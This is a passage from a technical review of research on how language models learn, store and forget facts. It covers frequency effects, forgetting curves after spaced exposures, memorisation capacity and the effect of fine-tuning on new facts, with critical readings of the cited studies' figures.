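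Another of the *LMEnt* experiments suggests that frequent facts are harder to dislodge. The researchers put a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had the model complete the same sentence. The model repeated the false answer most often when its training text had rarely mentioned the subject together with the true answer. The experiment tests how the model responds to a prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about how well a fact survives further training.

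The 8% for rare facts may overstate how much the model learned from a few chunks. The count covers only one interval, so a fact with few chunks in that interval may also have appeared earlier. Some questions ask for a person's country or religion, where there are few plausible answers and the name can be a strong clue. A model can use its existing knowledge to guess that someone with a Polish surname comes from Poland, without having learned anything from the text about that person.

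The model learned the largest share of facts in the last interval, even though the learning rate was lowest then. New facts may have been easier to learn because the model already knew more. But it had also seen many of the facts more times by then, and smaller updates overwrite less of what a model has just learned.

### How much models learn from few mentions

Models of different designs can learn different amounts from the same text. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained four models on the same Wikipedia text, about 5 billion tokens. GPT-2 and LLaMA are transformers. xLSTM is a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what came before, and Mamba2 is a state-space model, a related design. They counted a mention of a fact whenever its subject and answer appeared in the same sentence. To test recall, they gave each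 model several versions of a statement, each with a different answer, and checked which version the model assigned the highest probability.

| Design | Parameters | Fewer than 1,024 mentions | 1,024 mentions or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 26.2% | 83.4% |
| LLaMA | 208 million | 29.1% | 88.7% |
| xLSTM | 247 million | 26.4% | 79.4% |
| Mamba2 | 172 million | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 28.6% | 87.5% |
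| LLaMA | 360 million | 32.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 406 million | 29.0% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 432 million | 30.5% | 81.4% |

LLaMA did best on the less frequent facts at both sizes. GPT-2 is also a transformer and did worst on them, so the advantage does not belong to transformers in general. Christoph and colleagues summarised the differences by fitting a curve for the probability that a model answers correctly after x mentions:

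F(x) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

A higher α means a model learns more from each mention. Among the larger models, α was 0.120 for LLaMA, 0.106 for Mamba2, 0.100 for xLSTM and 0.098 for GPT-2. On these curves, LLaMA reaches 34% accuracy after 10 mentions, and GPT-2 needs about 18 to match that. The curves predict accuracy less well for very frequent facts. The larger LLaMA scored 85% on facts with at least 1,024 mentions, but its curve doesn't reach that level until a fact has millions of mentions.

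With no mentions, the formula gives a 12% chance of a correct answer. Some of this must be luck, since the model only has to choose from a list. The count also misses sentences that use a pronoun in place of a name, so the model may have seen some of these facts in training. Christoph and colleagues also suggest that models make educated guesses from other facts. If so, a fact that fits what a model already knows would be easier to get right even if the model had never seen it.

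Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare facts but not consistently on frequent ones. *LMEnt* found that size helped on facts that appeared in at least 100 chunks but made little difference on rarer ones. The two results are compatible if size helps most with questions that a model gets right about half the time, as it does in Smith and colleagues' formula. The *LMEnt* models had to produce the answer themselves and got very few of the rare facts right, while Christoph and colleagues' models were close to the maximum score on frequent facts.

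### Frequency and fit

Repetition may not be the only reason models recall frequent facts better. Texts about Dante discuss his exile from Florence and the city's politics, so even a text that leaves out his birthplace makes Florence a more likely answer. Different texts also state his birthplace in different words and may use different forms of his name.

Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question using different names for the same person or thing. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In an early test on the same model, changing the name changed the result for 23.7% of pairs of questions. Across the models with public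 training data, accuracy was higher for names that appeared more often in that data, and it often also rose with how often the person or thing was mentioned under any name. So a mention under one name seems to help only partly with questions that use another.

Variety of wording may matter as much as frequency. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which fine-tuned models could answer questions about a fact only if pretraining had presented it in several sentence patterns. Ten differently worded documents might therefore teach a model more than a hundred copies of one document, even though the copies would rank higher by count.

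Frequency can even be a clue to the answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62, on logarithmic scales, between how often text mentions a country and its area. A model could often pick the larger of two countries by choosing the one it has seen mentioned more often, without having learned the area of either.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether familiar entities explained their result by looking at questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. On these questions, accuracy did not correlate with the number of documents that mentioned the subject or the number that mentioned the answer. Taken at face value, this means that an obscure fact about a famous person was no easier to recall than one about an unknown person. But models do badly on such questions, which makes any advantage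 hard to detect. Famous people also have more competing answers, since texts about Dante mention many cities besides Florence.

Confusing questions are not the main reason models do worse on rare facts. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, and models showed a similar pattern when the prompt included the right paragraph. However, both tests measure how easily a reader can find an answer in a text. A fact that is easy to find may still be hard to store because it connects to little else the model has learned.

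None of these studies compares facts that fit what a model already knows with facts that don't, at the same number of exposures. Christoph and colleagues come closest, because they tested their models 42 times during training and grouped the facts by the number of mentions so far. For less frequent facts, accuracy at a given number of mentions rose early in training and then changed little. If a model's growing knowledge kept making facts easier to learn, that accuracy should have kept rising. But late in training, a model may have seen some of a fact's mentions much earlier, and forgetting could have hidden an improvement.

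## Controlled pretraining: how many exposures it takes and how fast facts fade

In controlled pretraining, researchers invent facts and decide when the model sees each one, which they can't do when they count how often facts appear in existing data. Some researchers add the invented facts to the training data of an ordinary language model. Others train small models from scratch on invented data alone, which gives them more control but makes the results harder to apply to real models.

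### Invented facts in an ordinary training run

Chang and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training data and copies of the model saved at many points during training. They resumed pretraining from copies that had seen about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They used GPT-4 to write 120 long descriptions of things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, with Zorgon as prime minister and Calidus as his deputy.

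Each training step used 2,048 sequences of text, about 4 million tokens in all, and an invented passage replaced part of one sequence. Forty passages appeared ten times each in identical wording, 100 steps apart. Another forty followed the same schedule but were reworded each time, and the last forty appeared once. Training then continued on ordinary text.

The researchers tested the model's knowledge of each passage with 15 sentences that lacked their last few words. Five came straight from the passage, five reworded those sentences, and five were supposed to require combining several parts of the passage. Some in the last group needed little combining. For example, one left out the name of the agreement that came out of Mars's diplomacy with Jupiter's moons, and the passage describes the Mars–Ganymede Pact as a result of that diplomacy.

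After every exposure, the log probability of the missing words jumped within a few steps and then fell again. The jump was largest for the exact sentences, smaller for the reworded ones and smallest for those that combined several parts. A passage's first exposure gave the largest gain, and later exposures gave smaller gains of about equal size. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. But a model that had seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had seen 170 billion.

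The gains faded quickly at first and then more and more slowly. For identical copies and exact sentences, the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens lost about a quarter of the original gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold. Chang and colleagues' fitted line is roughly

share of the gain left = 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000 ÷ t)

where t is the number of steps since the last exposure. This gives 60% after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000, 10% after 10,000 and nothing after 25,000, by which time the model has seen about 100 billion more tokens. The team followed the models for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, so the last two figures are extrapolations.

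### When spaced exposures add up

If the gain from seeing a fact disappears completely after 25,000 steps, a model that sees the fact less often than that has to start over each time. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap between exposures that still lets a model learn a fact the "learnability threshold", and suggest that it explains why models fail to learn rare facts however long they train.

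Suppose that each exposure to a fact adds 0.5 to its log probability, that the probability starts at 0.1%, and that each gain fades separately along the curve above. If exposures are 1,000 steps apart, then just before the next one, the latest gain has shrunk to 35% of its original size, the two before it to 27% and 23%, and the twenty-fifth most recent has disappeared. The remaining gains add up to 2.4 times the gain from a fresh exposure. Further exposures can't raise this total, because an old gain disappears whenever a new one arrives.

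| Steps between exposures | Share of a gain left when the next exposure is due | Probability after 10 exposures | Highest probability before an exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.88% | close to 100% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 30,000 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

With exposures 100 steps apart, the probability passes 50% after a little over 40 exposures, or somewhat later if the gains shrink as the probability rises. With exposures 1,000 steps apart, it never gets near 50%, even after thousands of exposures. In this example, the spacing of exposures matters more than their number.

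The ceiling depends on the shape of the forgetting curve at long gaps, which nobody measured. Chang and colleagues call the relationship a power law, but a straight line against the logarithm of time is a logarithmic curve, which eventually reaches zero, as a true power law never does. The two are hard to tell apart at short gaps. A power law that matches the logarithmic curve at 100 steps, with 60% of the gain left, and at 1,000 steps, with 35% left, stays within two percentage points of it between 100 and 1,500 steps. After 30,000 steps, that power law would still leave 16% of the gain. Ten exposures spaced 30,000 steps apart would then leave the same gain as 1.1 fresh exposures, and a hundred would leave the same gain as 7. Knowledge of rare facts would therefore build up slowly, with no threshold.

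Chang and colleagues warn that the real threshold may differ from their estimates and vary between facts, for example with the number of similar facts in the training data. How well a fact fits what the model already knows could therefore affect retention, as the theory suggested, but they didn't compare facts that fit with facts that don't.

The models forgot faster when each training step used less text, as steps usually do in fine-tuning. When the team repeated the runs with 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048, each exposure produced a larger gain. But for exact sentences in the case described above, the gain's estimated life fell from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Much of that drop is because smaller steps contain fewer tokens. Measured in steps, the estimate fell from about 25,000 to 11,000.

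### Identical copies and paraphrases

Training on identical copies produced larger gains than training on paraphrases, even on the reworded sentences. By step 2,000, about 1,100 steps after the last exposure, most of that advantage had disappeared. Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget duplicated text faster, and suggest this is one reason why removing duplicates from training data improves models.

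Their fitted lines give only weak support for this. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens. The last two columns follow from each line's slope and the point where it reaches zero.

| Test sentence | Lost per tenfold increase in steps: copies | Lost per tenfold increase in steps: paraphrases | Left after 1,000 steps: copies | Left after 1,000 steps: paraphrases |
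|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.21 | 35% | 37% |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 | 34% | 30% |
| Combines several parts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 34% | 34% |

The slopes favour paraphrases, but the share of the gain left after 1,000 steps is about the same for paraphrases and copies. Any large advantage would have to appear after the period the team observed. In the runs with 128 sequences per step, even the slopes were similar. The copies and paraphrases also described different invented things, so some of the difference may come from the passages themselves.

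There is better evidence that varied wording affects how well learning carries over to other phrasings. When the passages varied in wording, the gap between exact and reworded sentences almost disappeared. Ten paraphrases therefore seem to teach the content more evenly across phrasings than ten copies do. Varied wording may also help a model reason from a fact, but these runs don't establish that it makes the fact last longer.

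### The wait before a new model learns any facts

Chang and colleagues started with OLMo after it had already learned English and many facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier stage of learning. They trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and current city. Each person appeared about 32 times, in new combinations of sentences, and the researchers tested the model on sentence patterns that had not been used for that person in training.

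The model learned in three phases. It first picked up general patterns quickly, such as which universities exist. Its predictions then plateaued, and during this phase it still had not learned anything about specific individuals. After the plateau, it began to link people with their own details.

The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so a plateau that lasts twice as long contains about the same number of exposures per person. This supports one explanation Zucchet and colleagues consider, that a model needs to see several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the details belong to that person.

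The model was changing during the plateau even though its answers weren't improving. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. To predict an employer, the model must move information from the person's name to the place where the employer's name belongs. Zucchet and colleagues trained a fresh model using the attention patterns of one that had finished its plateau, and the fresh model had no plateau.

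A model can get through this phase sooner if some people appear more often than others in its training data. In one experiment with 128,000 people, the researchers started with a subset and added the rest later, and the final model got 95% of the details right. A comparison model trained on the same 83,000 people for the whole run got 98% of their details right, which is 63% of the details for all 128,000.

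Every detail was random, so the people in the first group had nothing in common with those who came later. Learning about the first group still helped with the later ones, because it taught the model how to look up a person. McClelland's network learned about the cardinal easily because it had already learned about birds, but here the model only needed to have learned the form of a biography. A fully trained language model has been trained on millions of biographies, so it may store a new one easily whether or not the content is plausible.

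When training switched entirely to biographies of new people, the model's knowledge of the original 64,000 collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial fall. Zucchet and colleagues saw more forgetting than Chang and colleagues did, probably because their training data changed more. Chang and colleagues replaced a small part of the data in a few steps and otherwise continued ordinary pretraining. How long a fact lasts therefore depends on what the model trains on next, as well as how much.

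### Whether models get better at storing new facts

In another experiment, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on facts about several groups of people, one group after another. Each new group was easier to learn than the last, until the falling learning rate made every update small. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found a similar improvement with meaningless data.

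They trained transformers to predict the next digit in 100,000 random sequences, each made of 100 zeros and ones. The sequence ranked k in frequency appeared in proportion to 1/k, so the hundredth appeared a tenth as often as the tenth. Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted at least 90% of its digits correctly. The number of presentations this took, n, followed the rule

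n = A k^(−α)

where A depends on the model. In models with 12 layers, α was about 0.7. A sequence ten times lower in the ranking therefore needed 10^(−0.7), or about a fifth, as many presentations. In models with one layer, α was about 0.85, and the rarer sequence needed about a seventh as many.

In a 12-layer model, a sequence shown a tenth as often needs only a fifth as many presentations to be memorised, so memorising it takes twice as many training steps. Nguyen and colleagues use this to estimate how fast the models improved at memorising. Let r(t) be the number of bits of a sequence that one presentation stores at time t, and R(t) the running total of r. Every sequence needs 100 bits, so one shown a tenth as often needs R to be ten times as large. If R grows tenfold when t doubles, R grows as t^3.3 and r as t^2.3, so each doubling of training time makes a presentation about five times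 as effective.

This estimate leaves out forgetting, so r combines better storage with better retention. The rule also exaggerates how much a single presentation improves. The most common sequence appeared about 21 times in every training step, so many of its presentations came before the model could store anything. If a model had memorised every sequence at the same moment, after a long plateau, α would have been 1 even though no sequence was easier to learn than another.

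Nguyen and colleagues ran a cleaner test by replacing all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance at once, but it recovered much faster than it had first risen. Sequences of the same rank now needed fewer presentations, and the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some after just one. The old sequences could not help predict the new ones, so the model must have learned a general method for storing sequences. They call this meta-memorisation. Further tests on one-layer models suggested that the attention layer learns to identify a sequence from its first digits, while the feed-forward layers store the digits that follow.

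This seems at first to contradict Chang and colleagues' finding that later versions of OLMo learned no better from an exposure than earlier ones. The lower learning rate late in training doesn't alone explain their result, which held when all three versions used the same rate.

The two studies covered different parts of training, however. Nguyen and colleagues started from random weights, while OLMo's earliest version had already been trained on 170 billion tokens. A model may learn how to store text early on and then improve little. This would match Christoph and colleagues' Wikipedia models, whose accuracy after a given number of mentions rose early in training and then levelled off. The studies also used different data. Nguyen and colleagues' models were trained on only one task and tested on more of the same task.

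They also measured speed differently. Chang and colleagues measured the gain from each exposure, while Nguyen and colleagues counted presentations until the model's predictions were mostly right. If later versions of OLMo start closer to the right answer, they could need fewer presentations even without gaining more from each one. Chang and colleagues didn't test the models' written answers, so we can't tell from their data whether this happens. To find out, someone could give the same invented facts to early and late versions of one model and count the exposures each needs before it gives the right answer.

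Faster learning late in training is poor evidence that new facts fit what a model has already learned, because models also got faster at learning the random sequences, which fit nothing they had learned.

### Storage after 100 and 1,000 exposures

A model also needs enough capacity to store a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models could store about invented people. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A birth month takes about 3.6 bits, and all the details in one person's biography, apart from the name, take about 48 bits.

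Models could store slightly more than 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of about 4 million people after 1,000 exposures each, or about 2 million after 100.

These figures describe how much a model can store in total, not how many exposures one fact needs. A model with spare capacity learned nearly all the details it saw, so 100 exposures can be enough when a model has few facts to learn. Writing each biography in many different ways did not use up extra capacity. The limit was slightly lower when the wording never changed, because the model used some of its capacity to memorise sentences.

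In their newer study, Nguyen and colleagues also found that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but they estimated only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. This doesn't overturn the earlier figure, because their models saw rare sequences far fewer than 1,000 times, and they estimated total storage from the rank of the rarest sequence that a model had memorised.

A model's design mattered more when facts were rare. With 1,000 exposures, LLaMA stored about as much as GPT-2, but with 100, GPT-2 could store about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA. Christoph and colleagues, however, found that LLaMA did better on less frequent facts in Wikipedia. Allen-Zhu and Li had updated GPT-2's way of tracking word positions, which may partly explain the difference.

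They also tested "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Ordinary models of the same total size stored 1.3 times as much as these after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times as much after 100. The gap was wider with fewer exposures, which matches Smith and colleagues' result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell well short of its predicted score only on the rare topic.

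Other text in the training data can make the same number of exposures much less effective. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The table shows how much the model could store about the original people, compared with 100 exposures and no added text.

| Exposures, with the added text | Storage compared with 100 exposures alone |
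|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times less |
| 300 | 3 times less |
| 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times less |

Going from 100 to 300 exposures increased storage almost sevenfold, which looks more like a threshold than a steady increase. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes similarly abrupt changes in how much a model learns, both as the model gets larger and as the share of knowledge-rich text in the mix increases. It also reports a power law relating model size to how often a fact must appear to be learned.

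Wider spacing can't explain the whole loss in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. When the added text covered only 1,000 people, the original facts were just as far apart, but storage didn't fall at all. A model soon learns such repetitive text, which then causes little error and changes few weights. New facts keep changing the weights, so they overwrite more of what the model has stored.

A marker at the start of every useful biography removed most of the damage. Storage after 100 exposures was then 2 times lower instead of 20 times lower, and after 300 exposures there was no loss. The marker works like a website's name at the top of a page. The model could learn from the data alone that marked text was useful, because marked facts came up again and most of the others did not. A new document in a familiar and reliable format might benefit in the same way, even if its content is surprising.

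### One, ten or a thousand documents

Someone who adds documents to a pretraining run usually can't control when the model will reach them. OLMo's run took about 360,000 steps to cover 1.5 trillion tokens. In a run of that length, a fact that appeared in only one document would get one exposure, which would raise its probability slightly. On Chang and colleagues' curve, that gain would be gone by the end of the run unless the model reached the document in the last 25,000 steps. The one-layer transformer that memorised some sequences from a single presentation gives little reason to expect better retention here, because it had trained only on sequences of the same kind.

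Ten documents scattered evenly through the run would be about 36,000 steps apart. If forgetting followed the logarithmic curve, each gain would vanish before the next document arrived, but if it followed a power law, a little would build up. Ten documents within the last thousand steps would be far more effective. Yet BLOOM, a much larger model, correctly answered about a quarter of Kandpal and colleagues' questions that had only around ten matching documents each. Some of those answers may have been guesses, and the count may have missed some relevant documents, but the result is still a reason not to treat the estimated threshold as a firm limit.

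A thousand documents would be about 360 steps apart, close enough for the gains to build up even on the logarithmic curve. With the gain of 0.5 per exposure from the earlier example, they would leave a total gain equal to about seven fresh exposures. That would raise a probability of 0.1% to nearly 4%, usually still too low for the fact to be the model's top answer. If the model had already partly stored the fact and gave it a probability of 2%, the same thousand documents would raise that to 40% or more.

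## Fine-tuning experiments: partly known facts and familiar entities

Fine-tuning experiments can directly test the theory's prediction that a partly stored fact takes fewer exposures to learn, because researchers can question a model about each fact before fine-tuning. They can also compare new facts about well-known subjects with new facts about obscure ones.

### From unknown to highly known

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted short questions, such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?", by how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could answer them before fine-tuning. They asked each question in ten prompts, each beginning with a different set of four example questions and answers, and recorded the greedy answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt.

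| Group | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | None right | Some right | 17% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% |

The weakly known facts are latent knowledge as this report uses the term. The team then fine-tuned the model for 50 epochs on 6,142 question-answer pairs, varying the share of unknown ones. Accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. By then, the model answered most of the known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, though it eventually learned them all.

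This doesn't tell us much about learning speed. A model that can already name a capital only has to learn the answer format, so it had little to learn from many of the known questions. A fairer test would be whether latent knowledge helps a model learn facts faster when it can't yet give them as its top answer.

### A head start on catalogue codes

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi came close to that comparison with 800 medical terms and their codes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA for 20 epochs. The model took a mean of 2.9 epochs to learn a term's code if at least one of 50 samples taken before training had been right, and 11.4 epochs otherwise. At five exposures per epoch, that is about 15 exposures compared with 57. Among the terms with at least one right sample, the mean was 1.0 epoch when at least a tenth of the samples were right and 3.4 epochs when fewer were.

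The real gap is probably wider, since the model still hadn't learned about 30% of the codes without latent knowledge when training stopped. But the group with latent knowledge seems to have been small. The results section reports final accuracies of 98.4% with latent knowledge, 69.7% without, and 71.9% overall, which implies that only about 60 of the 800 terms were in that group. The discussion section instead gives 100% with latent knowledge and 60% without, which would imply about 240.

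To separate latent knowledge from popularity, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a Cox model, a statistical method for studying the time until an event. The hazard here is the chance that the language model learns a term's code in the next epoch, given that it hasn't learned it yet. The table gives a hazard ratio of 2.72 for latent knowledge, so if the hazard is 5% for a term without latent knowledge, it is about 14% for an otherwise similar term with it. The abstract gives the ratio as 2.6, but the difference is small compared with the 95% confidence interval of 1.98 to 3.73.

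A Cox model also assumes that the ratio is the same in every epoch, but a standard test rejected this assumption. With latent knowledge, learning peaked in epoch 2 and had stopped by epoch 10, while without it, learning peaked in epoch 4 and continued until the end. The ratio is therefore only an average over all of training.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor of speed, but that ranking depends on how they scaled the variables. The ratio for latent knowledge compares terms that have it with terms that don't, while the ratio of 2.42 for disease annotations is for a difference of one standard deviation. For a difference of two standard deviations, the ratio would be 2.42², or 5.9. How often the term itself appeared in medical articles made no clear difference once the other variables were in the model.

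Because the codes are arbitrary, the experiment tests only whether a partial memory speeds up learning. It doesn't show whether a plausible new claim about ataxia would be easier to learn than an implausible one.

A second experiment supports this reading. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from a catalogue of gene functions and tested it on others left out of the training. The model initially got 379 of the left-out terms wrong, and it got 22 of these (5.8%) right in at least one epoch. Almost all of the gains were among the 40 or so terms for which the model had latent knowledge. Training seems to have brought out codes that the model had already partly learned, without teaching it to work out new ones. The 5.8% may be too high, because a term counted as a success even if the model got it right once and then wrong again.

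### New facts about familiar subjects

A model may also learn a new fact about a person more easily if it already knows that person well, even if it has no trace of the fact itself. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* by continuing the pretraining of small models on invented biographical facts, such as birth dates, universities and employers. Some facts were about subjects the models already knew, and others were about completely new ones.

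The team checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. Throughout training, this happened more often for the familiar subjects, either because the model started out better on them or because it learned them faster. This is also a much weaker test than whether the model answers correctly. Because the details were invented, the benefit came from knowing the subject, not from the new facts agreeing with old ones.

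In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) used real updates. They chose 50 people and places that appear very often in a large pretraining dataset and 50 that appear less often, then collected up-to-date versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages about them. They trained three models on these pages for ten epochs, using LoRA in every run. After each epoch, they asked the models ten questions about each subject and measured recall, the share of words in the right answer that also appeared in the model's answer.

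They conclude that the models learned updates about familiar subjects and then lost them, but hardly learned updates about the others. The contrast is much smaller in the average scores. In the table, "LoRA" means LoRA alone, and "step-wise" means LoRA with a penalty for moving far from the model's predictions in the previous epoch.

| Model and method | Familiar: before | After 2 epochs | After 10 epochs | Less familiar: before | After 2 epochs | After 10 epochs |
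|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, LoRA | 49% | 55% | 43% | 33% | 35% | 27% |
| OLMo 7B, step-wise | 49% | 56% | 50% | 33% | 42% | 33% |
| Llama 1B, LoRA | 38% | 43% | 48% | 22% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama 8B, LoRA | 60% | 61% | 60% | 44% | 44% | 42% |

Only the first row shows clearly larger early gains for familiar subjects. In the second row, less familiar subjects gained slightly more. Recall fell between epochs 2 and 10 in both OLMo runs but kept rising in the smaller Llama model.

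The contrast depends on a threshold, because Mousavi and colleagues counted a subject as learned once its average recall reached 60%. If one subject goes from 55% to 63% and another from 39% to 47%, both have gained eight points, but only the more familiar one counts as learned. If that subject slips back to 58% in the next epoch, it counts as forgotten. Familiar subjects started closer to the threshold, so they crossed it more often in both directions.

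Even the less familiar subjects, such as Rafael Nadal and Michelle Obama, each appeared in at least 1,000 documents in the dataset, so the study doesn't measure how well a model learns about someone it has rarely seen. The questions also mixed old facts with new ones, because they covered each page in general. OLMo scored 41% before any training, so many of the answers can't have depended on the updates.

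The loss was a poor guide to recall. In the first OLMo run, the loss fell throughout, even though recall ended below its starting point. The team then trained the smaller Llama model for 100 epochs on just the 100 main pages. Recall peaked at 37–38% in epochs 3 to 5 and then dropped to 20–23%, below the 30% it had scored before training, while the loss fell and then levelled off. One likely reason is that the loss averages over every token, and few tokens on a page carry a new fact. A model can therefore lower its loss by memorising the wording without getting better at answering questions.

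Recall may have fallen partly because the models became worse at answering questions of any kind. They had already been instruction-tuned, and continued pretraining on plain pages can undo that tuning. After ten epochs of LoRA alone in the main experiment, the smaller Llama model scored 27% on a social reasoning test with three options per question, where guessing would score about 33%. This suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. If so, it may also have stored some facts that it could no longer state.

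The evidence that models learn partly stored facts faster is much stronger than the evidence that they learn facts about familiar subjects faster. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment, latent knowledge cut the learning time by about three-quarters, and greater latent knowledge cut it further, as the theory predicts. Ou and colleagues found an advantage for familiar subjects, but a medical term's frequency didn't help the model learn its code, and average gains in the Wikipedia study were similar for familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Familiar subjects may be easier to learn about mainly because the model already has more of their facts partly stored.

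Completely new facts may have a further disadvantage. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their model learned about the people in its training data, it began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. When they later trained it on those people, it needed many steps to lose this false confidence.

### What models forget when they learn new facts

Gekhman and colleagues also asked what learning unknown facts did to the model's other answers. Their test questions had no subjects or answers in common with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. They fitted a straight-line formula to the results from every epoch and every mix of facts:

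accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy is a percentage, K is the share of the training set made up of known questions that the model had learned to answer, and U is the share made up of unknown questions it had learned to answer. With equal numbers of known and unknown questions, learning all the unknown facts should therefore lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the actual run, it fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question that weren't in the training set.

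Gekhman and colleagues call these new errors hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. They suspected that a model repeatedly rewarded in training for answers that have no basis in its knowledge may start to guess elsewhere. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model's accuracy on the questions it answered no longer fell with longer training. But it declined to answer more than 40% of the test questions, and this method can't teach the new facts.

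*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeats the experiment with newer models and treats the errors as forgetting. The team trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on highly known facts left out of training. Accuracy on these reached 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the team trained the model only on known facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

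The team's remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it picks up the question format, and save a copy. They then train on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (difference between the model's probabilities and the copy's)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and λ sets its weight. The table compares this method with others at the end of training.

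| Method | New facts learned | Left-out known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Known facts only | None in training | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers prevents forgetting because the model learns almost nothing new. Self-distillation lets the model learn nearly all the new facts while losing only about two points from its peak. The method also worked in two larger models, and it reduced forgetting from 7.4 points to 1.7 when the team fine-tuned the small model on an ordinary set of instructions and responses.

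### Why new names can damage old facts

To find out why models forget, the team taught the small Qwen model which country each invented place was in. One set of places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Another had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two more sets mixed both kinds of name. Before training, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

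| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known facts after learning 10,000 places |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name built from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model learned all the new places in every case. With a million places, it lost 39 points when the places had realistic names and no more than 4 when they had random labels. A shortage of storage doesn't explain the difference, because both kinds of name came with the same number of facts.

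The team's explanation resembles the formula for one training step in the first section. After a step on "Bergadena is in Greece", the score of an answer to the question about Milan changes by roughly

learning rate × (how strongly the step favours that answer) × (overlap between Bergadena and Milan)

If "Greece" gains enough to overtake "Italy", the model has forgotten that Milan is in Italy. The formula suggests that this forgetting comes from overlap combined with a conflicting answer. If Italian-sounding places were all in Italy, the same overlap should strengthen the right answer for Milan. That case would be closer to McClelland's cardinal than to his penguin.

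Many new facts push Milan's scores in different directions and partly cancel. Under the team's approximations, the risk of forgetting falls as this ratio rises:

m ÷ (η√(S/d))

Here m is the gap between the right answer's score and its closest rival's, η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. If that average stays the same, a hundred times as many new facts make √S ten times as large, so an old fact would need ten times the gap to be equally safe. The team uses the formula only to predict which facts are more at risk, not how many the model will forget.

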